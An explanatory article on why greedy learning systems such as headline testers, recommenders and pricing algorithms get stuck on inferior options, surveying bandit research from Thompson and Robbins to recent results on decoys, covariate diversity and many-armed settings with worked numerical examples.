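# Exploration failure and local optima: why systems that optimise clicks or rewards get stuck on tested options

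## What does it mean for a system to be stuck on the options it has tested?

Exploration failure occurs when a system that learns by trial keeps choosing whatever has scored best so far and stops trying the alternatives, so it never collects the data that would show one of them to be better. It can happen wherever software picks an option, measures the response and uses that measurement to pick again. Examples include websites that test headlines, recommender systems that rank films or posts, and reinforcement learning programs, which learn from numerical rewards rather than from worked examples.

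A news site might have one article and two possible headlines. Headline A is already on the page, and 5% of the visitors who see it click. Headline B would get 6%. The site's operators expect one million visitors and don't know either rate. Showing everyone A would get about 50,000 clicks, while showing everyone B would get about 60,000.

A and B are the site's options, which researchers also call arms. A is the incumbent, the version in use that any new version has to beat. The reward is the number the site records after each choice and tries to maximise, here 1 for a click and 0 for none. The multi-armed bandit problem is to choose repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards while seeing only the reward of the option chosen. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay differently.

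The problem is hard because when a visitor sees headline A and does not click, the site learns nothing about whether that visitor would have clicked on B. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, calls this bandit feedback and contrasts it with two easier cases. An investor who buys one stock can look up how every other stock performed that day, which is full feedback. A shop that sells an app at one price can infer that the same customer would have paid any lower price, so it learns about some of the prices it did not offer.

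Exploration means showing headline B to find out how good it is. Exploitation means showing whichever headline looks better on the evidence so far, and an algorithm that always does this is called greedy. Exploration and exploitation compete because each visitor sees only one headline.

Regret is the total expected reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. The site loses 0.01 expected clicks for each visitor who sees A instead of B, so showing A to all million visitors gives a regret of 10,000 clicks. This regret is linear, meaning that it grows by the same amount with each visitor. An A/B test is a randomised experiment that shows different versions to different users and compares a metric. If the site splits its first 20,000 visitors evenly, the test adds 100 clicks of regret. The total stays at 100 if B wins and is shown to the remaining 980,000 visitors, but rises to 9,900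 if A wins by luck and is shown to them instead.

### Patients, coins and firms

Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, traces the first statement of this problem to Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, in 1933. In the usual trial, researchers give two treatments to equal numbers of patients and draw their conclusions at the end. Thompson saw no objection to letting the data guide treatment earlier, "however meagre" they were, and thought this mattered most where data come in slowly or the individuals treated are valuable. Jacko also repeats the statistician Peter Whittle's story that the problem exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War.

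Robbins (1952), apparently unaware of Thompson, restated the problem with two coins in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*. A player gets $1 for each head, does not know the bias of either coin, and wants the largest total. The player's only decision is which coin to toss next. Robbins then calculated how much a player following different rules would lose in the long run by not knowing which coin is better. A player who picks a coin at random and sticks with it can lose as much as 50 cents a toss. One who keeps a coin after heads and switches after tails loses at most 17.2 cents a toss.

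For the two headlines, this rule would barely improve on a coin flip. At least 94 visitors in 100 do not click, whichever headline they see, so the rule would switch nearly every time. By Robbins's formula, it would lose about 4,970 clicks over the million visitors, compared with 5,000 for a coin flip. Robbins also had a better rule: play whichever option has the higher average so far, except at fixed and increasingly rare moments, when the player must try A, or must try B, regardless of the score. The forced trials stop a bad early average from becoming permanent, and the average reward tends to that of the better option. *Herbert Robbins* (Lai and Siegmund, 2018) follows this line of work through to web advertising, where the quantity to maximise is the click rate.

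March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, applied the same two ideas to firms. Firms that only exploit are likely to end up "trapped in suboptimal stable equilibria", which March attributes mostly to feedback. The returns from exploration are less certain, come later, and often go to another part of the organisation, so learning from experience favours refining what the firm already does.

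In one of March's simulations, an organisation has 50 members who hold beliefs about 30 facts. The members learn from the organisation's official view, and the organisation updates that view using the beliefs of members who are more accurate than it. Eventually everyone agrees, though not necessarily on the truth. When members adopted the official view quickly, they agreed sooner but ended up knowing less, because the organisation could learn only from members who still disagreed with the official view.

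In March's account, unlike the headline case, a firm gets better at an inferior method by using it, which makes a superior method it has hardly practised look even worse. Headline A stays at 5% however often the site shows it, so only missing information can keep the site using it.

### Wrong estimate, missing option, wrong measure

Suppose the click rate has stayed at 5% over half a million visitors. There are at least three possible explanations, and each needs a different fix.

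The site may have a wrong estimate of B. Suppose it showed each headline to 100 visitors and got 7 clicks for A and 3 for B. Even if B's true rate is 6%, it would get three clicks or fewer from 100 visitors about one time in seven. A greedy site now shows only A. A's average drifts down from 7% towards its true rate of 5% and almost never falls as low as 3%, while B's estimate stays at 3% because correcting it would take more trials of B. This is lock-in, which means that a learner has permanently stopped trying a better option. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), drawing on earlier theory, treats some chance of this failure as typical when a learner chooses greedily among separate options.

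A hundred visitors is a poor test, but larger tests can also pick the wrong winner. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) describes 32,487 tests that the publisher Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. Each version got 3,569 showings on average, and 1.52% of showings led to a click. For headlines, Upworthy would run the test for a fixed number of showings and then give the rest of the traffic to the winner. Suppose two headlines have about that click rate, but one is truly a fifth better than the other, the same proportion as B to A. With 3,569 showings each, the better one would still finish behind in roughly 15% of tests. Ye and colleagues note that methods that shift traffic during the test can also settle on an inferior headline, especially when traffic is small.

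Alternatively, the site may have estimated both headlines correctly but never tested the best option. Perhaps a headline C would get 9%, but nobody has written it. Testing A against B won't find it, however much traffic the site uses. At Upworthy, editors wrote several versions for each article and showed readers only the ones they thought most promising, between four and five on average.

An option can also be missing because the site tests only small changes. If its writers only ever change one word of the current headline, A, and every such change lowers the click rate, then A is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it even though a very different headline would do better. *Four pitfalls of hill climbing* (Said, 2016) describes this as a landscape in which a product that moves uphill in small steps can stop at the top of a low hill. Testing headlines that differ more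 from A helps, whereas running the same one-word tests on more visitors would only confirm more precisely that A is a local optimum.

The word "exploration" obscures this difference because it has two meanings. In the basic bandit problem, the list of options is fixed, and exploring means trying the options on it. March uses the word to include search, discovery and innovation, so his meaning also covers writing C. A company with an excellent bandit algorithm has dealt only with exploration in the narrower sense.

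Finally, the site may be using the wrong measure. Suppose it has found B and shows it to everyone, and no possible headline gets more than 6%. The site is then not stuck as measured by clicks. But B may get its extra clicks by promising something the article does not contain, and the publisher presumably wants people who read to the end and come back. Clicks are a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal people care about. In the Upworthy tests, users saw a headline and sometimes a picture, but not the article, before clicking, so the quality of the article could not affect the count.

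More exploration does not fix this and can make it worse, because a site that tests more headlines for clicks will find the most misleading one sooner. A site that stayed on A because it failed to explore might have served its readers better. To fix the problem, the site has to start by changing what it records.

Said separates local peaks from changes that do badly at first and well later, once customers have got used to them. A company that drops such a change after a one-week test has made a measurement error, though it can look like a failure to explore. The company tried the option and may have measured that week's response accurately, but it treated one week's response as representative of a year's. Repeating the same one-week test would produce the same mistake.

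### What the site can learn from its own records

The site that showed A to all one million visitors can estimate A's click rate to within about 0.04 percentage points either way at the usual 95% confidence. It has no data on B, so its log would look the same if B's true rate were 2%, 6% or 30%. It therefore cannot calculate its own regret, because regret depends on the rate of the best option, and the log does not record the 10,000 missed clicks. The log of a stuck system can look the same as the log of a system that has found the best option.

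*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) defines a decoy as an alternative description of the world in which an option that is actually inferior is the best one, but has the same average reward as in reality. For the headline site, "A gets 5% and B gets 4%" is a decoy. More data on A cannot rule it out, because the decoy and the true description predict the same data on A.

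Outside knowledge can sometimes rule out the decoy. If the site knew that the two rates add up to 11%, it could work out from A's record alone that B gets 6%. Slivkins and colleagues give two options with a known total as a case where greedy choice succeeds, but sites rarely have this kind of information about headlines.

The records do include the number of times the site has tried each option, which bears directly on the problem. A 3% average from 100,000 showings is much more reliable than a 3% average from 100, and a system that stores only the averages loses this information.

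The averages also tend to be too low. In the unlucky start above, A's early estimate was too high at 7% and B's was too low at 3%. A's error shrank because the site kept showing A, while B's remained because the site stopped showing B. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. They offer it as another explanation for why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change, which others usually attribute to character or culture. On this account, people and organisations may be acting on their experience, which includes no further results from the options they gave up on early.

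Partial avoidance is enough to produce the bias. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who only cut back on an option that looks inferior. A site that reduces B to a small share of its traffic gathers evidence about B more slowly than about A, so it takes longer to correct an underestimate of B than an overestimate of A. Nearly all of the site's discarded headlines will have scored badly, but some of those scores are low only because the site stopped collecting data after a bad start.

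## How does always choosing the current best shut out a better option?

The greedy algorithm compares the average reward each option has produced so far, so every option needs at least one trial at the start.

Suppose two options succeed 50% and 60% of the time, and an algorithm tries each once, then always chooses the one with the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better option fails its trial and the worse one succeeds, so their averages start at 0 and 1. The worse option's average then drifts down towards 0.5, but it can never reach 0 because it includes a success. The better option's average stays at 0, so the algorithm never tries it again.

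The algorithm can also lose the better option when both options fail their first trial, which also happens with probability 0.2. If it breaks ties at random, it keeps picking between them until one succeeds, then chooses that one every time. The worse option succeeds first 5 times in 11, which adds about 9 percentage points to the chance of getting stuck on it. The greedy algorithm therefore locks onto the worse option at least 29% of the time, with some further risk when both first trials succeed.

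Each choice of the worse option yields 0.1 fewer successes on average. Over a million choices, a run with the 0-and-1 start loses about 100,000 successes. Since a fifth of runs start this way, the average loss over all runs is at least 20,000, and it doubles over two million choices. Regret therefore grows linearly with the number of choices, even though most runs go well.

After the unlucky start, the algorithm rates a 50% option at 100% and a 60% option at 0%. As with the two headlines, it later corrects only the overestimate. This does no harm when the underrated option really is worse. With probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the better option succeeds on its first trial and the worse one fails, and the algorithm then never tries the worse option again. This choice is correct by luck, since it rests on as little evidence as in the unlucky case.

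### A hundred trials for each headline

More trials make a bad start less likely but don't rule it out. Suppose the news site shows headlines A and B, with true click rates of 5% and 6%, to 100 visitors each before it becomes greedy. By the binomial formula, B gets four clicks or fewer about 28% of the time. Its estimated click rate is then at most 4%, which is below A's true rate and low enough for the site to lock in on A.

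The 28% is only a rough guide to the risk of lock-in, and in one respect it is too high. A's average moves around a lot in the first few hundred showings, and if it dips below B's estimate, the site shows B again. When B has exactly four clicks, A's average stays above B's 4% from the start only about 36% of the time. Adding up the cases from zero to four clicks gives about a 16% chance that B is never shown again after its first hundred showings.

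In another respect the 28% is too low, because lock-in can start later. B might draw six clicks in its first hundred showings, get more showings, and then have a bad stretch that takes its average below 5%. The total risk of lock-in is therefore above 16%, but finding its exact value would take a simulation. If B's estimate is above 5%, the site cannot stay on A permanently, because A's average eventually falls below that estimate and the site goes back to B.

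### Hot stoves and learning traps

Denrell and March call this asymmetry in people and organisations the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on a cold one either. In a simple example, one option always pays $5 and another pays $0 or $10 with equal probability, so both are worth $5 on average. A person tries the risky option and gives it up permanently once its average payoff so far falls below $5. Half of the people who follow this rule leave after one trial, about 75% within ten trials, and about 92% within a hundred. An observer would probably conclude that they dislike risk, although the rule contains no such preference.

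Denrell and March also find that slower learning, less precise learning and less reliable memory weaken the bias. A person who reacts less to one bad result is more likely to try that option again, but also stays longer with options that really are poor.

People can also get stuck without any bad luck. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, study "learning traps", which are false beliefs that remain stable despite extensive experience. Participants in their task repeatedly decide whether to open a package, and chance plays no part in the payoffs. Opening a blue square package loses one point, opening any other package earns one point, and leaving a package closed earns nothing (as summarised by Bordalo, 2025).

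The trap comes from attending to too few features. Someone who loses a point on a blue square may decide that blue packages are bad and stop opening them, and so never find out that blue packages of other shapes earn points. If half the packages are blue and half of each colour are square, skipping only the blue squares earns three points for every four packages. Avoiding everything blue earns two, the same as opening every package.

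When Rich and Gureckis showed participants results only for the packages they opened, most made choices that fitted a rule about one feature. When participants also saw results for the packages they left closed, most made choices that fitted the correct rule about both features. Since the packages and payoffs were the same, this comparison is good evidence that missing data sustained the false belief. It also shows that the problem was not simply too hard for the participants. With feedback only on their own choices, people still fell into the trap when the experimenters added various interventions that should have helped.

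Adults may be more likely than children to miss a better option by sticking with the current best. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik used a task with a learning trap, in which players could lose rewards by exploring. Across three studies, preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the task's true structure better.

### A price that gives no information

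Economists studied a similar problem in pricing. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who chooses among a finite set of prices without knowing how demand responds to them. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), Rothschild found that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the truth about demand. Andrew McLennan extended the result in 1984 to a seller who can choose any price in a range, and called the outcome incomplete learning.

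Rothschild's seller plans ahead and takes into account that an experiment now can raise profits later. But later profits count for less than present ones, so another experiment can eventually cost more than it is worth. The best plan therefore carries some risk of ending up at the wrong price. A greedy seller takes a larger risk because they ignore what a trial might reveal.

Harrison and colleagues analyse a greedy seller, who always charges the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer. In one example, the seller knows that demand follows one of two lines. At price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first line and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. The best price is about 0.78 if the first line is correct and about 1.33 if the second is. The lines cross at a price of 1, where a customer buys with probability 0.5 under either line.

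Suppose the seller thinks the second line is correct with probability two-thirds. The price with the highest expected revenue is then exactly 1. A sale is equally likely under both lines at that price, so the seller learns nothing from the result and offers the next customer the same price. The seller can go on like this forever, earning 0.50 per customer when the right price would earn 0.54 under the first line or 0.53 under the second. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who starts with other beliefs can also drift towards this price and stay there. They also give two modified rules that keep the total expected loss below a fixed bound, however many customers arrive.

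The news site is wrong about a headline because it has too little data on it. The seller, however, can have any amount of data on the current price and still not know which line is correct, because the two lines differ only at other prices.

### How far early data protects a greedy learner

The old example with one trial of each option left open whether a reasonable amount of initial data would solve the problem. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first general answer for two options with no known relationship between them. In its model, customers arrive one at a time, read all the earlier reviews of two products, and buy one. If everyone buys the product with the better average review, they together carry out the greedy algorithm.

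Each product starts with N reviews. The easy argument for failure supposes that all N initial trials of the better product go badly. For an option that succeeds 60% of the time and gets 100 trials, the probability of that is 0.4 to the power of 100, or about 10⁻⁴⁰, which nobody needs to worry about. Banihashem and colleagues prove a much larger lower bound on the probability that no customer ever buys the better product:

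(c₁ / √N) × e^(−c₂NΔ²)

Here Δ is the gap between the two success rates, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on N or Δ, provided that both success rates stay away from 0 and 1. While N is below about 1/Δ², the exponential factor stays close to a constant and the bound falls only as 1/√N, so collecting a hundred times as many initial reviews cuts the bound to a tenth. Once N is well above 1/Δ², the exponential factor makes the bound fall very quickly.

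The headlines follow the same pattern. B's estimate falls below A's true rate about 28% of the time after 100 trials, about 8% after 1,000, and less than 0.001% after 10,000. So a large initial test protects a greedy site when the gap is one percentage point, but the site doesn't know the gap in advance. For a gap of a tenth of a point, the same protection takes roughly a hundred times as many trials, although each wrong choice loses only a tenth as many clicks.

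The proof combines two events:

- The better option's initial average is unusually low.
- The worse option's average never falls to that level, however many customers choose it.

If both events happen, no customer ever chooses the better option. The events are independent because each depends on a different option's results, so the bound is the product of their probabilities. The 16% figure for the headlines comes from the same two events.

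Adding more inferior options can increase the risk of failure. When one good option competes with many equally inferior ones, any of the inferior options can have a lucky run that keeps customers away from the good one. The guaranteed risk grows with the number of inferior options, up to a limit of one half. Banihashem and colleagues also ran simulations with success rates of 55% and 45%, and of 51% and 49%. Over 1,000 runs of 1,000 choices each, greedy choice had substantial failure rates, and a small fixed bonus for uncertain options reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

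Another of their results covers customers who start with beliefs instead of reviews. Suppose customers expect product 1 to satisfy 70% of buyers and product 2 to satisfy 50%, and these beliefs are well calibrated, meaning they match how such products turn out over many similar cases. Then the probability that nobody ever tries product 2 is at least 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

The expected difference between the products starts at 0.2 and changes as reviews come in. Because the beliefs are well calibrated, its average over all possible futures must stay at 0.2. Customers switch to product 2 only if the difference falls to zero or below, and the difference can never exceed 1. The probability that nobody switches must therefore be at least 0.2, or the average would be too low.

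In this version, the probability that product 2 never gets a trial is at least the gap in initial expectations, so a bigger early lead for product 1 raises that minimum. Often this does no harm, because product 2 is worse. But if the initial beliefs give product 2 a high enough chance of being much better, the harmful cases are common enough to make expected regret linear.

### Decoys and self-identifiability

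In these models, a learner can't use results for one option to judge the other. But learners often know something about how the options are related. For example, a shop can assume that sales at $10 and $11 will be similar. Slivkins and colleagues work out exactly when such knowledge stops greedy choice from getting stuck on a worse option.

Their learner has a list of possible reward tables, each giving an average reward for every option, and knows that one table on the list is true. The greedy algorithm finds the table that best fits the data so far, by least squares, and chooses the best option in that table. A decoy, in this setting, is a table on the list that gives the true average for its own best option, although that option is really inferior. A problem is self-identifiable if, for every inferior option, knowing its true average would be enough to establish that it is inferior. This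 is the case exactly when the list contains no decoy. Slivkins and colleagues illustrate the definitions with very small lists, one of which contains just these two tables:

| Table | Option 1 | Option 2 | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| True table | 2 | 3 | Option 2 |
| Decoy | 2 | 1 | Option 1 |

Suppose each reward is the option's average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and each option gets one trial. About 16% of the time, option 2 returns less than 2. That result is closer to the decoy table's prediction of 1 than to the true average of 3, so the decoy fits better and the algorithm chooses option 1. Both tables predict an average of 2 for option 1, so every later reward fits them equally well. The decoy therefore keeps its early advantage, and the algorithm forever earns an average of 1 less per choice than it would from option 2.

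If the other table is the true one, option 2 has an average of 1 and greedy choice is safe. The algorithm may start with option 2 by mistake, but repeated trials will show that its average is 1, which rules out the table in which it is best.

The algorithm does not always have to find the true table. Another list contains the tables (2, 1, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (7, 6, 5), and the first is true. Learning that option 1 has an average of 2 leaves the first two tables possible, but option 1 is not the best in either, so the algorithm moves on.

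The main theorem has two halves. In both, K is the number of options and t is the number of choices so far. In the first half, Γ is the smallest non-zero difference, on any option, between the true table and any other table on the list. The second half defines Γ the same way, but with the decoy in place of the true table.

1. If the problem is self-identifiable, expected regret is at most the number of initial trials plus a constant times (K/Γ)² × log t. This holds for any initial data, and the loss per choice fades to nothing.
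2. If there is a decoy and each option starts with one trial, there is a positive probability p that the algorithm chooses the decoy's best option forever. Expected regret is then at least p times the loss per choice times the number of choices after the initial trials, so it is linear.

To prove the first half, suppose the algorithm keeps choosing an inferior option. The option's observed average eventually comes within Γ/2 of its true value, which rules out every table that gives the option a different average. The option is inferior in all the remaining tables, so the algorithm stops choosing it. The proof of the second half again multiplies the probabilities of two independent events. The initial results for the other options must look like the decoy's, and the chosen option's average must stay close to its true value from then on.

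Greedy choice deserves little credit for succeeding in a self-identifiable problem. Slivkins and colleagues point out that any algorithm succeeds in such a problem if it avoids options it has already established to be inferior.

Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost all instances of several standard problems, including those where rewards are a linear function of an option's features and those where similar options must have similar rewards. In the second kind, almost any inferior price can be a decoy. Suppose a table gives that price its true average and makes rewards fall on both sides of it as fast as the similarity rule allows. The price is the best one in this table, and the shop cannot rule the table out by charging that price. Greedy choice can succeed when the learner also sees varied information about each user.

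The theorem does not establish how likely failure is. It guarantees only that p is at least e^(−cK/Γ²), where c is an unspecified constant. With two options and a Γ of 0.01, the exponent is −20,000c. If c were 1, this minimum would have more than 8,000 zeros after the decimal point. The true probability can be far higher, and is 16% for the two tables above. A positive p makes regret linear in theory, but a company deciding whether to run a greedy system needs to know whether p is 16% or practically zero. The second half of the theorem also assumes only one initial trial per option, so it does not show how much a larger initial test would help.

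### Users who explore a little for themselves

The customers in the 2023 model each make one purchase, so they have no reason of their own to explore. Real users often make several choices in a row. Someone who wants a picture from an AI system may try a few prompts and then post the results. If everyone explores a little, their combined exploration might prevent lock-in.

*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* shows that letting users explore for their own benefit is not enough in general to prevent this failure. Each user sees the results of all earlier users, then plans up to m choices between two options to maximise their own benefit, where m is at least 2. Each choice has a small cost. For any fixed m, there is a positive probability that users permanently give up on the better option after a limited number of trials, so expected regret is linear. The result holds whether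 users care about the sum of their rewards, only the best one, or only the worst one.

A user tries a doubtful option only if good results could change that user's later choices. Suppose that option 1's estimated success rate is 50%, and that users initially consider every success rate for option 2 equally likely. If option 2 then fails five times in a row, its estimated rate falls to 1/7, or about 14%. A user with five choices could see it succeed at most four times before the last choice, which would raise the estimate only to 5/11, or about 45%. Because that is still below 50%, no such user has a reason to try option 2, and the next user arrives with the same information.

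With these starting beliefs, m failures in a row are always enough to make users give up on option 2. If option 2's true success rate is 60%, the chance that its first m trials all fail is 16% when m is 2, about 1% when m is 5, and about 0.01% when m is 10. The paper's general lower bound also shrinks exponentially as m grows. Users could also give up in other ways, and how the true risk depends on m is an open question.

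Always choosing the current best doesn't shut out a better option if rewards involve no chance and users care only about their best result, because the first user tries both options and everyone then knows which is better. Learning also succeeds if users need just one success, attempts carry no penalty and nobody can stop early. After a success, a user's remaining choices don't affect their outcome. They pick at random, and later users learn from the results. With two choices per user, this fails if users quit whenever another attempt would gain them nothing.

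## Why do many systems not explore, and when do they get away with it?

An operator who knows about lock-in may still have good reasons to run a greedy system. Exploration makes results somewhat worse for today's users and mostly benefits users who come later. The news site's test lost 100 clicks among the first 20,000 visitors, while the later visitors who saw B made about 9,800 more clicks than they would have on A.

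Slivkins and colleagues point out that exploration also complicates the algorithm and, at large scale, needs more engineering and more agreement within the company than exploitation alone. Someone has to defend showing users an option that the company estimates is worse.

In some systems, users rather than the operator choose which options get tried. A shop cannot force its customers to buy and review an unknown product, and customers tend to pick products that are familiar or have good reviews.

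### Persuading users to try something unknown

In 2014, Kremer and colleagues began a line of research on giving users a reason to explore. The platform does this mainly by controlling information, because it sees every earlier result and can choose to show each user only a recommendation.

Suppose product A is equally likely to be worth 1 point or 7 points to every customer. Product B has a 30% chance of being worth 10 points and is otherwise worth nothing. The expected values are 4 for A and 3 for B, so the first customer buys A. If A turns out to be worth 7 and everyone can see this, nobody will ever buy B, although B might be worth 10.

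Now suppose the platform hides the first result. It recommends B to the second customer whenever A was worth 1, and half the time when A was worth 7. A customer who is told to buy B knows that A is worth 1 with probability two-thirds and 7 with probability one-third. That makes A worth 3 on average, the same as B, so the customer loses nothing by following the advice. The platform gets a trial of B in half of the cases where no one would otherwise have tried it. With these numbers, it can get the third customer to try B in all the remaining cases, because by then a recommendation of B may also mean that someone has tried it and found it was worth 10.

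Slivkins and colleagues note that such schemes add cost and complexity. This one also stops working if customers can read the first review.

### Is it fair to experiment on users?

The objection to exploring is strongest in medicine. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, point out that it may be unethical to give a patient any treatment other than the one that looks best. Suppose an old drug cures 50% of patients, and a new one is equally likely to cure 40% or 56%. On present evidence, the new drug gives a patient a 48% chance of a cure. A doctor who owes each patient the best available treatment cannot prescribe the new drug, even if the results would help other patients.

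The best case for experimenting is the benefit to later patients. If the hospital gives 1,000 patients the new drug, it expects 20 fewer cures among them, but a trial of that size would almost always reveal the drug's true cure rate. If that rate is 56%, the next 10,000 patients get 600 extra cures. There is a 50% chance of this, so the expected gain is 300 cures. A hospital that never tries the new drug also decides for those 10,000 people, who are unlikely to object because nobody will ever know what they lost.

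Informed consent partly answers the objection about the doctor's duty, which a larger total does not, because a patient who knows the odds can agree to take part. Website users usually haven't agreed to anything so specific, but the stakes of a headline test are tiny, and many of the same readers come back and share in the benefit. When the evidence favours neither option, a random choice leaves nobody worse off in expectation. The objection is much harder to dismiss when the evidence clearly favours one option and a mistake could do serious or permanent harm.

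### When different users supply the missing trials

A context is what the system knows about a user or situation before it chooses, such as a reader's interests. If contexts vary enough, a greedy system can try every option without deliberately exploring.

Suppose half of the news site's readers are sports fans, and the site measures how many minutes more or less than usual people spend reading. With each headline, fans read some unknown number of minutes more than usual, and everyone else reads that many minutes less. The true numbers are 1 for A and 2 for B, but after an unlucky start the site's estimates are 1 for A and 0 for B.

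The site shows A to fans because it estimates that they will spend 1 minute more than usual on A and no extra time on B. It shows B to everyone else because its estimates for them are −1 for A and 0 for B. These other readers spend 2 minutes less than usual on B, so the site can infer that fans would spend 2 minutes more. Its estimate of B for fans rises from 0 towards 2, and once it passes 1, the site starts showing them B. If every reader were a fan, the estimate would stay at 0 and the site would never show B again.

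Bastani and colleagues describe each person by a list of numbers X, and each option i by a list of unknown weights βᵢ. The expected reward is the weighted sum Xᵀβᵢ. The greedy algorithm estimates an option's weights from the people who received it, then gives each new person the option with the highest predicted reward. Their condition, covariate diversity, requires a constant λ₀ > 0 such that, for every list of numbers u,

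λ_min( E[ XXᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀

The term 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} equals 1 for people on one side of a cut through the population and 0 for everyone else. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, measures how much information those people give about the weights in the direction where they give least. Every flat cut through the origin must leave people on both sides who are varied enough to reveal every weight.

With two options, the greedy algorithm makes this kind of cut, because it chooses option 1 when Xᵀ(β̂₁ − β̂₂) is positive, where the hats mark estimates. The condition covers every possible cut, even one based on badly wrong estimates, so both options keep receiving varied people and the estimation errors shrink. Under some milder technical assumptions, Bastani and colleagues prove that regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, which is the best possible rate.

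The condition fails if one option can have more general appeal than another. Giving each option a baseline reward adds a constant 1 to every person's list, and some cuts then leave nobody on one side. Headline B can then look worse for both fans and everyone else, so nobody sees it. Real headlines surely differ in general appeal, so a news site could not rely on this theorem.

Variety also helps only if the site can use results from one group to predict another's. In the example, the site could learn about fans from other readers' reactions to B because its model included the fact that fans react in the opposite way. A site that estimated each group separately would have two ordinary bandit problems and could get stuck in either. Slivkins and colleagues find that even with varied contexts, greedy choice can fail on almost every problem if the only known structure is that similar contexts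 and options have similar rewards. Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, doubt that contexts are diverse enough in many practical settings.

### Greedy until the data run thin

Since operators rarely know whether the condition holds, Bastani and colleagues propose an algorithm called Greedy-First. It chooses greedily for an initial period. After that, it sums the matrices XXᵀ of the people who received each option and finds the smallest eigenvalue of each sum. If any of these eigenvalues falls below λ₀t/4 after t people, the algorithm switches permanently to a method with forced exploration.

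In the sports example, XXᵀ is always 1, so the sum is the number of readers who saw the headline. λ₀ is one-half. After 8,000 readers, the site would stay greedy only if at least 1,000 of them had seen each headline. The test also triggers when an option is worse for everyone, since a good algorithm should then rarely choose it. The operator can respond by exploring that option or dropping it.

Bastani and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated problems in each of several settings, with two options and 10,000 people per problem. When covariate diversity held, greedy choice did best and Greedy-First never switched to exploring. When they added a baseline, greedy choice did very badly on average, and its regret grew linearly. Greedy-First did best in that setting, although it switched in only 69 of the 1,000 runs. It switched in 139 when the researchers gave some competing methods wrong starting assumptions.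 The large losses came from the few runs that needed exploration.

They also tested the methods on patient records. In a dataset on monitoring unborn babies, greedy choice got stuck. In another, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, it did better than every method that explored, even though it never prescribed the high dose. Few patients needed that dose, and with the limited number of patients in the data, learning when to prescribe it would have led to more wrong doses than never prescribing it. This result counts every wrong dose as equally bad. Despite its good average, greedy choice got the dose wrong for every patient who needed the high one, so it would do poorly if those mistakes counted for more.

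### A comparison on more than 500 datasets

Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, ran a much larger comparison of greedy choice and methods that explore. They used classification datasets, in which every example has a known correct label. Each algorithm picked a label for each example and learned only whether that label was right.

The best method overall was RegCB, which favours options that could plausibly turn out well given the data so far. Greedy choice came a close second. Across 330 datasets not used for choosing settings, RegCB did significantly better than greedy choice on only 7 more datasets than it did significantly worse on. By the same measure, greedy choice beat epsilon-greedy, which makes a fixed share of its choices at random, by 54 datasets.

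This result depends on how losses are scored and how each method is tuned, which an operator might not think about. The researchers had scored a correct label as a loss of −1 and a wrong one as 0. When they used 0 for correct and 1 for wrong, which describes the same task, RegCB's lead over greedy choice grew from 7 datasets to 64. With the original scoring, but with each method tuned separately for each of 530 datasets, RegCB led greedy choice by 30 datasets, and Cover-NU, another method that explores, led it by 93. Bietti and colleagues suggest that greedy choice gained less from tuning because it has fewer settings to adjust.

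Greedy choice could be the best method on datasets where an ordinary classifier makes few mistakes. Headline clicks are far noisier, since even the better headline gets no click 94% of the time. The simulated tasks also stayed the same over time, while the interests of a site's readers change.

Even where greedy choice earns as much as other methods, its logs are less useful for evaluating other policies. Analysts can estimate how a different policy would have done by dividing each logged reward by the probability of the choice that produced it. If a site shows B to a random 1% of visitors, each click on B counts a hundred times. A greedy site never shows B to visitors for whom it prefers A, so it has no clicks on B from those visitors to reweight. RegCB's best version has the same drawback because it also chooses without randomness.

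### Many good options

A greedy system can also do well with no information about its users if many of its options are good. Headline B had a 28% chance of a bad start in its first hundred showings. If the site had ten headlines as good as B, the chance of all ten starting that badly would be about three in a million. The site could lose nine of them to bad luck without harm, as long as it kept the tenth.

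Suppose N options have an average reward within ε of the best, and individual rewards vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. Jedor and colleagues show that the probability that each of these options at some point has an observed average more than ε below its true average is at most e^(−Nε²/2). For an ε of 0.1, this limit is 95% with 10 such options and 0.7% with 1,000. If at least one of them never falls that far below its true average, the greedy algorithm always has a good option with a high estimate, and it leaves a bad option once that option's observed average drops below this estimate.

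How many options a system needs to get away with not exploring depends on how long it will run. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) puts the threshold at √T options for a system that makes T choices, or 1,000 options for a million visitors. This assumes that the options' average rewards come from a common distribution with a fair share near the top, such as one spread evenly between 0 and 1.

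For rewards of 0 or 1, they prove that the regret of greedy choice among k options over T rounds is at most about the larger of k and T/k, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term is the regret from trying every option once. The second shrinks as k grows, because more of the options are close to the best. The terms are equal when k is √T, which gives a regret of about √T, and no algorithm can do much better. If there are more options than this, the system should pick about √T of them at random and ignore the rest.

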